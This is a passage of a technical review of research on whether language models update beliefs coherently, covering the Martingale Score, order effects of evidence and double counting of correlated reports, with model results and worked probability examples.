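Without seeds, the probabilities from a long run of answers were much less accurate than those from a single direct answer. Five seeds restored accuracy and reduced the drift but worsened calibration. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave the best calibration on these questions and also beat the direct answer on the two other sets of questions, by 4 and 9 points.

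### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues looked for predictable updates in written reasoning. They regressed each change in a model's expressed confidence on the confidence before it:

posterior − prior = M × prior + constant + error

He and colleagues call M the Martingale Score. If M is 0.10, the average change will be six percentage points higher for estimates that start at 80% than for those that start at 20%. A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment. The score applies to each step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer.

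The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market. The opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. For the remaining questions, a model acted as an area chair at a machine learning conference and decided whether to accept a paper after reading its abstract and reviews. In all three cases the model received no new information while it reasoned, so any update came from its own arguments.

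Each cell in the table gives the score with no special instructions, then with a prompt telling the model to consider that it might be wrong, then with one telling it to argue only for its existing belief. All the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.06 / 0.07 |
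| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.09 / −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.10 / −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.09 / 0.10 |

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the table trained to reason at length, had the weakest tendency overall. Asking a model to be critical of itself made little difference on average.

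He et al. also had each model debate a copy of itself. None of the 18 forecasting scores from these debates differed significantly from zero, but scores for paper reviews reached 0.25.

All three negative scores come from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief. If M measured only entrenchment, that prompt should have produced some of the highest scores.

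### A coherent forecaster with a positive score

A positive score does not by itself show irrational updating, because the priors may have been underconfident. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 60% to some claims and 40% to others, but 70% of the first group and 30% of the second turn out to be true. She then receives one report about each claim from a source that she correctly believes is right 65% of the time. A supporting report raises a 60% estimate to 73.6%, and a contrary one lowers it to 44.7%. Supporting reports arrive for 56% of the claims in the first group, so her average estimate for them rises to 60.9%. By symmetry, her average for the second group falls from 40% to 39.1%. Her Martingale Score is 0.09, similar to many in the table, although every update follows Bayes' rule.

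Researchers can check for underconfidence on the forecasting questions by comparing the first estimates with how often the events happened. They can't do this for the opinions on r/ChangeMyView, where the average score was highest, because those have no outcomes.

He and colleagues offer evidence that the movement is harmful. They compared the absolute value of the Martingale Score with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. For step-by-step reasoning about forecasting questions, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. If reasoning were only correcting underconfident priors, there would be no obvious reason for higher Martingale Scores to accompany worse forecasts.

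But this is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and method, and He and colleagues go too far in calling it causal. An instruction to give one side of an argument could raise the Martingale Score and also worsen the forecast, without either effect causing the other. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not establish the link for paper reviews, where the outcome was a conference's decision, which is often unpredictable.

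They also report that updates brought estimates slightly closer to the outcomes on average, but exaggeration alone can have that effect. If 60% of the claims that a model rates 60% likely are true, raising all of these estimates to 70% reduces their average distance from the outcomes from 0.48 to 0.46 but worsens the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25.

### Noise and the judge

Random errors in the measured prior push the score down. If a prior is recorded as too high by chance, the next estimate will probably be lower even if nothing has changed. For a perfect updater, the expected score is

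M = −(noise variance) / (variance of true priors + noise variance)

If the true priors and the errors have standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.10, the score is −0.01/0.0725, or about −0.14. Independent errors lower the score, so they cannot explain positive scores and may have made them too low. But the judge model, usually GPT-4o, rated all the steps of a text in one response, so an error at one step may have carried over to the next, which would make this bias smaller.

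A bigger problem is that He and colleagues describe the ratings as the confidence a model expressed, but they prompted the judge to give its own probability at each step, "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer". The judge gave its first probability before reading any of the reasoning, so the first prior is GPT-4o's own view of the question, and the later estimates partly reflect how persuasive GPT-4o found the text. If GPT-4o gave too much weight to one-sided arguments, the score could be positive even if the model that wrote them had not become more confident.

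He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. This suggests that the judges broadly agreed on which texts supported a claim. It is weaker evidence that they agreed on the step-to-step changes of a few percentage points that determine the score.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives another test from the martingale property. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain. The paper defines the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. Under Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

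They illustrate this with a forecaster who estimates the chance that two fair coins will both land heads and sees the tosses one at a time.

| Tosses | Estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the drop in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to zero. A forecaster who over-updated to 70% after the first head would have an average movement of 0.2775, which is 48% too much. One who moved only to 35% would have an average of 0.1725, which is too little.

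For an update from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

This is positive whenever an estimate moves toward 50%, even if it overshoots. It is always zero when p is 50%, so a forecaster who always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the evidence, would pass.

The formula also implies that if the updates average zero, the average excess movement equals −2 × M × the variance of the priors, where M is the Martingale Score. Excess movement and a negative Martingale Score are then the same finding on different scales, so one does not independently confirm the other.

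The test shares other limits with the Martingale Score. It assumes that the forecaster's prior matches the true frequency, and random errors inflate the measured movement. Both base-rate neglect and over-updating can cause excess movement, so the test alone cannot distinguish them. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, the forecasters' estimates moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified.

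### Over-updating on laboratory results

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026) applied both tests to newer models that reasoned before answering and received new evidence. The models were GPT-5.4 at medium effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, a model chose 3 to 10 experiments and received their results from an existing dataset. One task was to find the best combination of ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration for a chemical reaction.

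GPT-5-mini read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular ligand, belonged to the best combination. The researchers analysed these probabilities in six of their seven datasets. They also varied the information in the prompt. One version gave the real chemical names, another replaced most of them with labels, and a third disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and birds.

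The researchers corrected both tests for measurement noise. For the Martingale Score, they used the previous round's estimate as an instrument, since its error should be unrelated to the errors in the next update. For excess movement, they estimated the noise from how often successive changes reversed each other, then subtracted that estimate. They then tried the corrections on noisy probability measurements from a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly.

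| Simulated Bayesian agent | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement | 0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the corrections, the perfect agent appeared to overreact. With them, neither measure differed significantly from zero.

The language models still overreacted after the corrections. In every version of the prompt and at every step, excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative. The first update had about three times as much movement as later ones. The researchers got the same result when they inferred the probabilities from the models' choices of experiments.

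The corrections remove random errors but not consistent ones. The study found that the recorded probabilities were clearly overconfident, but could not determine whether the models or the judge were responsible. Accurate evidence tends to pull overconfident priors back, so even a coherent updater would seem to overreact. Underconfident priors have the opposite effect. The judge may also have recorded a model's plans as its beliefs. In one case, a model wrote that it should probably choose a concentration of 0.1 or 0.153, and the judge gave 0.153 a 45% probability of being best. A model that tried different options in successive rounds to learn about them could therefore seem to be changing its beliefs.

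Neither test can detect a failure to look for evidence, since a model could update perfectly on every result it sees and still miss the answer. When GPT-5.4 saw the real chemical names in one task, 63.3% of its selections used X-Phos, a ligand that appears often in the scientific literature, and 5.6% used the best ligand. When the problem was disguised, 12.3% used X-Phos and 48.5% used the best ligand. In a fifth of the runs with real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned the best ligand in its reasoning.

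He and colleagues found entrenchment, whereas this study found overreaction. The study attributes the difference to models drifting further towards their initial views when they reason without new data, but giving new data too much weight when it arrives. That fits both sets of results, but the experiments also used different models, tasks and judge instructions. The noise correction does not explain the difference, because independent errors would have made He and colleagues' scores too low rather than too high.

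The strength of the evidence may also matter. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A few results from a search space with as many as 159,129 combinations are usually weak evidence about which combination is best. If language models behave as people do, the same models might update too little on a decisive result.

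## The same evidence in a different order

The martingale tests use a single sequence of evidence. An experimenter can also present the same evidence in different orders and compare the final estimates. When the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, each one adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds, so their order should not affect the final estimate.

The same holds for overlapping evidence, although each item's likelihood ratio then depends on what came before it. Suppose a full laboratory report multiplies the odds of an infection by 6, and a summary of the report multiplies them by 4. After the full report, the summary adds nothing. After the summary, the rest of the report multiplies the odds by another 1.5. The total is 6 either way, because the probability of both items splits equally well in two directions:

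P(E₁ | C) × P(E₂ | E₁, C) = P(E₂ | C) × P(E₁ | E₂, C)

The estimates along the way can differ, but the last one should not.

### When the order should matter

The rule applies to a fixed set of evidence, and sometimes rearranging the items changes the evidence, most often because their order shows when things happened. If a note recording a fever comes before one recording no fever, the patient has recovered, but in the reverse order the patient has fallen ill. *DPPM* (2026), which describes a memory system for personalised language models, proves that if later updates replace earlier ones, a system that pools its evidence without regard to order cannot be right in both cases. But if each note is dated, its position in the prompt should make no difference.

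When a source chooses the order of the evidence, that order may also be informative. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) simulates trials that present the same evidence with the most incriminating items either first or last. Suppose a juror knows that a prosecutor always leads with the strongest item, and the first item is weak. She can infer that the rest is weaker still and lower her estimate of guilt before hearing it, which would not be justified if the first item had been drawn at random.

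Other evidence changes the meaning of whatever follows it. Moving the sentence "the next witness has a conviction for perjury" makes it refer to a different witness. But "the night porter has a conviction for perjury" should discredit the porter's testimony wherever the sentence appears, so a juror who has already heard that testimony should go back and discount it.

A test has to exclude all of these before it can count an order effect as an error. Random draws from an urn exclude them by design. With news items or documents, the experimenter has to put dates and sources in the text and avoid items that refer to their neighbours.

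### Order effects in people

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, in which people start from their current estimate and adjust it for each new item of evidence. In one version, a supporting item of strength s raises an estimate p by s × (1 − p), and a contrary item of the same strength lowers it by s × p. A contrary item therefore lowers a high estimate more than a low one. Starting from 50%, a supporting item of strength 0.3 followed by a contrary one gives 65% and then 45.5%. The reverse order gives 35% and then 54.5%.

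This is a recency effect, but the model predicts primacy in some conditions, such as when people hear a short, simple series and give a single judgement at the end. Format also affects small language models, as the gap between single prompts and conversations in BayesBench showed. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites more recent work in which people often gave the latest outcome the most weight.

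*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) found that order effects may come from a minority of people. A wheel selected one of two decks, and participants drew four cards from it, putting each card back. In one version, one deck was 60% blue and the other 60% orange. Participants gave a probability after every draw, and all the cards drawn so far stayed on screen, so forgetting could not explain an order effect.

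Three blue cards and one orange one should raise the probability of the mostly blue deck from 50% to 69.2%. The average answer was close to this, at 68.7%, but answers were about ten points lower when the orange card came last than when it came second or third. Answers for the second and third positions differed by only one point. The drop came from only a quarter to a third of participants. Across both versions of the experiment, their estimates were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last, and often favoured the wrong deck. The same people tended to make this mistake after three cards and after four.

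Sarnoff also tested whether people's next estimate depends only on their latest posterior and the new signal, as Bayes' rule requires when signals are conditionally independent. Someone who has reached 60% by drawing cards should react to another blue card exactly as she would if the experimenter had told her that the prior was 60%. Participants did both tasks, and their estimates averaged 6.9 points higher after four cards, the last of them blue, than in the matching one-card task. With more informative decks, split 80–20, the gap was 13.6 points.

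The majority who showed no order effect also failed this test. Sarnoff suggests that people look at all the cards together instead of revising their last number. If so, a regression that treats each answer as an update of the previous one misdescribes what they do. Grether's regression treats answers this way when researchers apply it to a sequence.

### How a running estimate forgets

Suppose an estimator does work from the last number, but gives it a weight a below 1 in log-odds at each step. If wₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of the nth item, then

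logit(pₙ) = a × logit(pₙ₋₁) + wₙ

Substituting the same equation for each earlier estimate gives

logit(pₙ) = wₙ + a wₙ₋₁ + a² wₙ₋₂ + … + aⁿ logit(prior)

An item k steps old keeps a fraction aᵏ of its original weight. With a = 0.8, the latest item counts in full, the one before it keeps 80% of its weight, and an item four steps old keeps 41%. As with the fading count of coin flips, the total weight of equally strong items levels off, here at five times the weight of one new item.

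Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 50%, and five reports arrive from sources that are right 65% of the time. Three reports support the claim and two contradict it, so its final probability should be 65%. This estimator ends at 71.9% if the contradicting reports come first, and at 46.3% if they come last, wrongly rating the claim as more likely false than true.

Sarnoff's order-dependent participants made the same kind of mistake, but the formula does not describe their pattern well. For three blue cards and one orange one, a weight of 0.8 gives 66.3%, 63.4% and 59.5% when the orange card comes second, third and last, so the estimate falls by similar amounts each time. Participants' estimates were almost the same for the second and third positions, and much lower when the orange card came last.

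Kawada and Kellis derive the same geometric decay for language models and report that evidence given in sequence produced the order effects they predicted. If the weights of 0.20 to 0.65 that they measured after a single outside answer applied at every step, an item four steps old would keep between 0.2% and 18% of its weight. That is probably too much forgetting for evidence in one prompt. Even at 0.65, the combined weight of all the evidence could never exceed that of three new items, far less than the models in *Same Answer, Different Future* gave a long record of coin tosses. A model with all the evidence in its prompt doesn't have to work from its previous estimate, so its order effects may have another cause.

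### Why transformers are sensitive to order

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process many tokens in parallel. They usually rely on positional encoding, an extra signal that marks each token's position in the text. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that this signal is the source of order effects in tasks where order carries no information.

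They gave Qwen2.5-7B sets of 16 examples from a random process, each in 16 different orders, and recorded the token probabilities for the next outcome. They then restarted the position numbers at each example, without changing the text or the model's parameters. The variance across orders fell by a factor of 21, but the predictions became slightly worse. The log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) rose from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660, so removing information about position is not a general remedy.

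Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips, with and without positional encoding. Order had no effect, to within rounding error, on the models without positional encoding. With any of four standard encodings, the variance across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that sensitivity to order comes from the encoding and not the architecture.

The experiment does not support a claim this strong. The researchers built these networks so that order could not affect the output without positional encodings, so the variance had to be zero when they were absent. Adding the encodings produced a variance thousands of times smaller than the 0.005 they measured in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the larger model's sensitivity to order probably comes from what it learned to do with positions, since order matters in nearly all the text it trained on.

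*Lost in the Middle* (2025) points to another cause, based on experiments with several networks trained to recall lists. A recurrent network, which reads items one after another and needs no positional encoding, strongly favoured the start of the list, but T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. The paper attributes primacy largely to generating text from left to right, and recency to training tasks that mostly require recently seen information.

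### Bayesian on average

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail the martingale tests, but argue that the failures matter only as far as they worsen predictions. For a given set of evidence, let b be the Bayesian prediction, q the model's prediction in one ordering, and q̄ its average over all orderings. Then

average of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The left side is the expected error of a single ordering, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The right side is the error of the averaged prediction plus J, the extra loss from relying on one ordering. J is never negative, so averaging the probabilities never increases the expected loss.

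The averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were close to Bayesian. For a process with two outcomes, they diverged from the Bayesian predictions by 0.011 bits after 4 examples and 0.002 bits after 256. For a process with four outcomes, the divergence was 0.116 bits after 4 examples and 0.005 bits after 256. The short sequences are the more informative test, because after 256 examples Bayesian updating and counting frequencies give nearly the same predictions.

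A model's estimates can be right on average over orderings but wrong in every one. Suppose the coherent estimate is 60%, and a model gives 50% for one order and 70% for the other. The average is correct and J is only 0.03 bits, but a user who sees only one order gets an estimate that is ten points off and can't tell in which direction. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the orderings share. If the model gave 75% and 85%, the average would still be twenty points too high.

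To get the average, a user has to run the model once per ordering, so 16 orderings cost about 16 times as much. The benefit varies a great deal:

- On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples cut the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. Accuracy stayed at about 70%. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order.
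- On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B, which corresponds to about 11% more probability for each correct token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was only 0.010.

So changing the order of the evidence affected Qwen2.5-7B much more than changing the order of worked examples. The models tested date from 2024 and answered without reasoning, and a model can predict the next token well without estimating well whether a claim is true.

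### Early or late

Tests on small models often find primacy, where earlier evidence has more influence. A rule that discounts old evidence at every step predicts the opposite. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open models of up to about 14 billion parameters on biomedical questions, each accompanied by one correct and one incorrect document. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, although for Qwen3.5-9B the difference was only 2.1 points and not statistically significant. Swapping the documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) also found that Gemma 4 consistently favoured early items, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold with the wording and layout of the prompt.

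Models that take images or sound can favor the evidence that comes last. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told six small models to answer from an attached image or recording and added a description that contradicted it. Placing the attachment after the description raised the share of answers that followed the attachment in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. Order made little difference when the description was irrelevant.

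An earlier study had found the reverse, and they traced the conflict to its design, in which the task instructions moved along with the text. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same 807 examples, moving the image last made the share of answers that followed the image fall by 28.6 percentage points when the instructions moved too, but rise by 9.5 points when they stayed in place. Measuring the effect of evidence order therefore requires keeping everything else in the prompt where it was.

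The same caution applies to *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, July 2026). Dixon gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.0-mini problems with an exact posterior and converted their token probabilities into estimates. When Dixon paraphrased the prompt, the estimates stayed within a preset margin of the originals in 93.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4.0-mini. When Dixon put the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers, the figures dropped to 70.8% and 81.3%. This shows that layout can matter more than wording. It does not show whether either model favours early or late items, because the evidence moved as a single block. The test also covered only 24 scenarios, with two repeats of each.

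### One strong result among neutral ones

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports an October 2026 experiment that isolates the effect of a single item's position. Each prompt states a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line, and lists ten experimental results. One result strongly supports the hypothesis, and the other nine are neutral. The supporting result appears first, fourth, seventh or tenth, while the neutral ones stay in the same order. The experiment used 768 hypotheses from three areas of biology.

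Bias is the estimate when the supporting result comes first minus the average estimate for the other three positions, with estimates in decibans (ten times the base-10 log-odds). Adding one deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26, which moves an estimate of 50% to 55.7%. A positive bias means the result counts for more when it comes first.

| Model | Reasoning | Bias (decibans) | 95% interval | Effect on an estimate of 50% |
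|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | Off | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 | Off | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 | On | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0 | Off | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0 | On | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 trained on this kind of forecast, and the classifier is a variant that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts of any model but also had the largest bias.

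Reasoning shifted the bias toward later items by almost the same amount in both matched pairs, 0.49 decibans for Qwen3 and 0.45 for Ibis0. The paper describes this as a reduction in bias, which is true of Qwen3, but Ibis0 went from a small bias toward the first position to a slightly larger bias toward later ones. Reasoning seems to have weakened primacy rather than sensitivity to order in general.

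All these effects are small in percentage points, partly because some of the models barely react to evidence. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.27 is about a fifth of its average movement toward the truth over 16 pieces of evidence. For Qwen3 with reasoning off, the fraction is about a sixth. These fractions are rough because the 16 pieces included weak and contrary results.

The average can also hide order effects that cancel out. A model whose estimates moved up by three decibans on half the hypotheses and down by three on the other half would have a bias of zero. The probe also cannot show what happens when strong pieces of evidence conflict, because only one result in each prompt carries much information.

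A model whose estimates don't depend on the order of evidence could still combine that evidence badly, for example by averaging log-odds instead of adding them. A second probe therefore paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one, and compared their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects, averaging over both orders. The discrepancy was 7.54 decibans for Qwen3 with reasoning off, 2.87 for Qwen3 with reasoning on, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

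### How often frontier models change their answers

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested whether 18 models available in May 2026 changed their answers when the evidence was reordered. Each question came with three to six short passages or two to six ranked documents, and each model answered it under six orderings. The table shows the share of questions on which a model's six answers were not all the same. The Claude and Gemini models could reason for up to 8,192 tokens, and the ChatGPT models were set to medium effort.

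| Model | Passages rearranged | Documents rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 20% | 13% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 40% | 27% |

More capable models generally changed their answers less. Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, the smallest model tested, did so on 72% of the questions with rearranged passages.

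These figures make the problem look more common than it is for someone who asks once. If each answer independently had a 4.5% chance of differing from the model's usual one, about 24% of questions would get at least one different answer in six attempts. Most questions in these two tests also had short written answers, which the researchers compared as text, so rewording an answer could count as changing it. Some questions came without the passage needed to answer them, so the model had to guess.

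Some of the changes also come from randomness in the models' output. To estimate how many, Paruchuri and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 3.1 and Gemini Flash 3 some of the questions six times with the material in the same order, and found substantially fewer changes than when they rearranged it. They did not run this check on the Claude and ChatGPT models, so it is unknown what share of those models' changes came from the order.

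Counting changed answers is also a coarse way to measure how much an estimate shifts, because a move from 51% to 49% can reverse an answer while a move from 95% to 60% leaves it the same. The models' stated confidence could not replace the test, because it understated the risk of a changed answer by 9 to 62 percentage points.

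## Repeated reports and shared sources

Repeating a piece of evidence, like rearranging it, should leave the final estimate unchanged. Suppose a local paper reports that a factory will close and cites the factory's manager. Four more articles then appear:

- A second paper reprints the article word for word.
- A third paper publishes the same article in different words.
- A reporter from a fourth paper interviews the same manager.
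- A reporter from a fifth paper learns from a supplier that the factory has cancelled its orders.

The reprint and the rewording add no evidence, because the first article was their only source. The second interview with the manager adds a little, since the first reporter may have misheard, but it cannot correct a mistake by the manager. Only the supplier's account deserves full weight as new evidence, provided the supplier didn't hear of the closure from the manager. A reader who gives full weight to all five articles is double counting the manager's account.

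### How much a second report adds

To extend the example of a 25% claim and reports that are right 65% of the time, suppose a source first forms a view that is right with probability a. Each report from that source states the view but reverses it by mistake with probability e. The chance that a single report is right is then

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, keep this figure at 65% and vary the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report from a source is right and whether another is. At a dependence of 0.3, a is 74.9% and e is 19.9%. The likelihoods of three supporting reports from one source are

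P(three supporting reports | claim true) = a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³ = 0.387
P(three supporting reports | claim false) = (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³ = 0.135

The likelihood ratio is 2.87, compared with 6.40 for three independent reports. On the log-odds scale, the three reports are worth 1.702 independent ones.

| Dependence | Source's view is right | Report reverses the view | Value of three agreeing reports | A 25% estimate becomes |
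|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 68.1% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 48.9% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 42.3% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 38.2% |

Reports that share a source are not necessarily redundant. When the dependence is 0, the source is always right and every mistake happens in the reporting, so three reports from one source provide as much evidence as three from different sources.

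At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds 0.527 times as much evidence as an independent report, and the third adds 0.176 times as much. Even an unlimited number of reports could only reveal the source's view, which is right 74.9% of the time, so the estimate would never pass 49.9%. Two independent reports would raise it to 53.5%.

A supporting report and a contrary report from the same source cancel, so two supporting reports and one contrary report provide exactly the same evidence as one supporting report at any dependence below 1.

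Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, cites experimental evidence from the economists Enke and Zimmermann (2019) that people systematically neglect the correlation between reports and double count information from common sources, an error known as correlation neglect. Someone who neglected the correlation completely would answer 68.1% in every row of the table. The same error could lead a user to treat an AI adviser's echo of the user's own opinion as a second opinion.

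### Six reports from two sources

In late October 2026, Shao and colleagues gave language models 2,976 problems based on this model of reporting, 744 at each level of dependence. Each problem had a hidden state of 0 or 1, a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%, and six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt included an explanation of how the reports arose, the source of each report, the prior, the dependence and the values of a and e, so every problem had an exact posterior.

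Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking off, and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning effort set to none. The table shows the weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as the equivalent number of independent reports.

| | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
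| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Opus came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in 2,974 problems, and Sol did so in 2,975.

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. At a dependence of 1, where the second and third reports add nothing, its weight of 2.9 would raise a 25% estimate to about 67% instead of 38.2%. Double counting doesn't explain all of this, because Haiku also gave independent reports too much weight.

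Luna leaned towards the prior, repeating it in more than half of its answers. Its estimates therefore barely changed, whether the reports were redundant or informative. Luna would have scored well on a test that only checked whether repeated reports changed the estimate. The weights for Haiku and Luna are rough summaries, since no single weight fitted either model's answers closely.

Haiku and Luna differ from Opus and Sol in more than their settings, so comparing the models cannot show how much of the difference in their results comes from reasoning. With thinking off, Haiku could still write text before its answer, and its replies averaged 189 tokens. In a later run, Shao and colleagues told it to write only the answer. Its replies then averaged 15 tokens, and the number of answers within 0.1 points of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The drop suggests that Haiku had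 been doing part of the calculation in its visible text, although the two runs also took place at different times.

Shao and colleagues also replaced one report with a new report from the same source, or with a copy or paraphrase of an earlier one. Opus and Sol updated their estimates by the right amount for a new report, and they treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. But they did not have to detect the repeats, because each line of the prompt gave the number of the original report.

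### When counting each source once backfires

A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as 65% reliable.

This rule is correct when dependence is 1 but discards evidence at any lower level. If three independent reports support the claim that starts at 25%, the rule raises the estimate to 38.2% instead of 68.1%. It can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. If a contrary report arrives first and two supporting ones follow, the estimate should rise to 38.2%, but the rule lowers it to 15.2%.

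At a dependence of 0, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 problems. Their typical error (the root-mean-square distance from the exact posterior) rose from less than 1 to 21 percentage points. The instruction was at fault, since both models had given the right answers without it.

Haiku also followed the rule closely, but for Haiku the effect depended on how redundant the reports were. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

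| Dependence | The rule itself | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, told to count once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| 0.3 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| 0.6 | 11.1 | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 17.7 | 3.2 |

Luna improved slightly at a dependence of 0, from 28.1 to 25.5 points, although it hardly followed the instruction. It gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 problems where that answer differed from the prior. How closely a model follows such an instruction is therefore a poor predictor of whether the instruction helps.

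A developer could use more of the evidence by taking the majority view of each source's three reports. Shao and colleagues calculate that this rule would have a typical error of about 14 points at a dependence of 0, compared with 21 for using only the earliest report. They also tried a note instructing models to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models' estimates, but it left most of Haiku's error in place at a dependence of 1.

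All of these problems stated the exact dependence, which real reports never do. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence with one of four verbal levels and withheld a and e. Opus and Sol had both matched the original posterior in all 998 problems when they had the full information, but now Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. The mismatches were not necessarily errors, because the original posterior relied on numbers that the models no longer had.

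### Copied news stories

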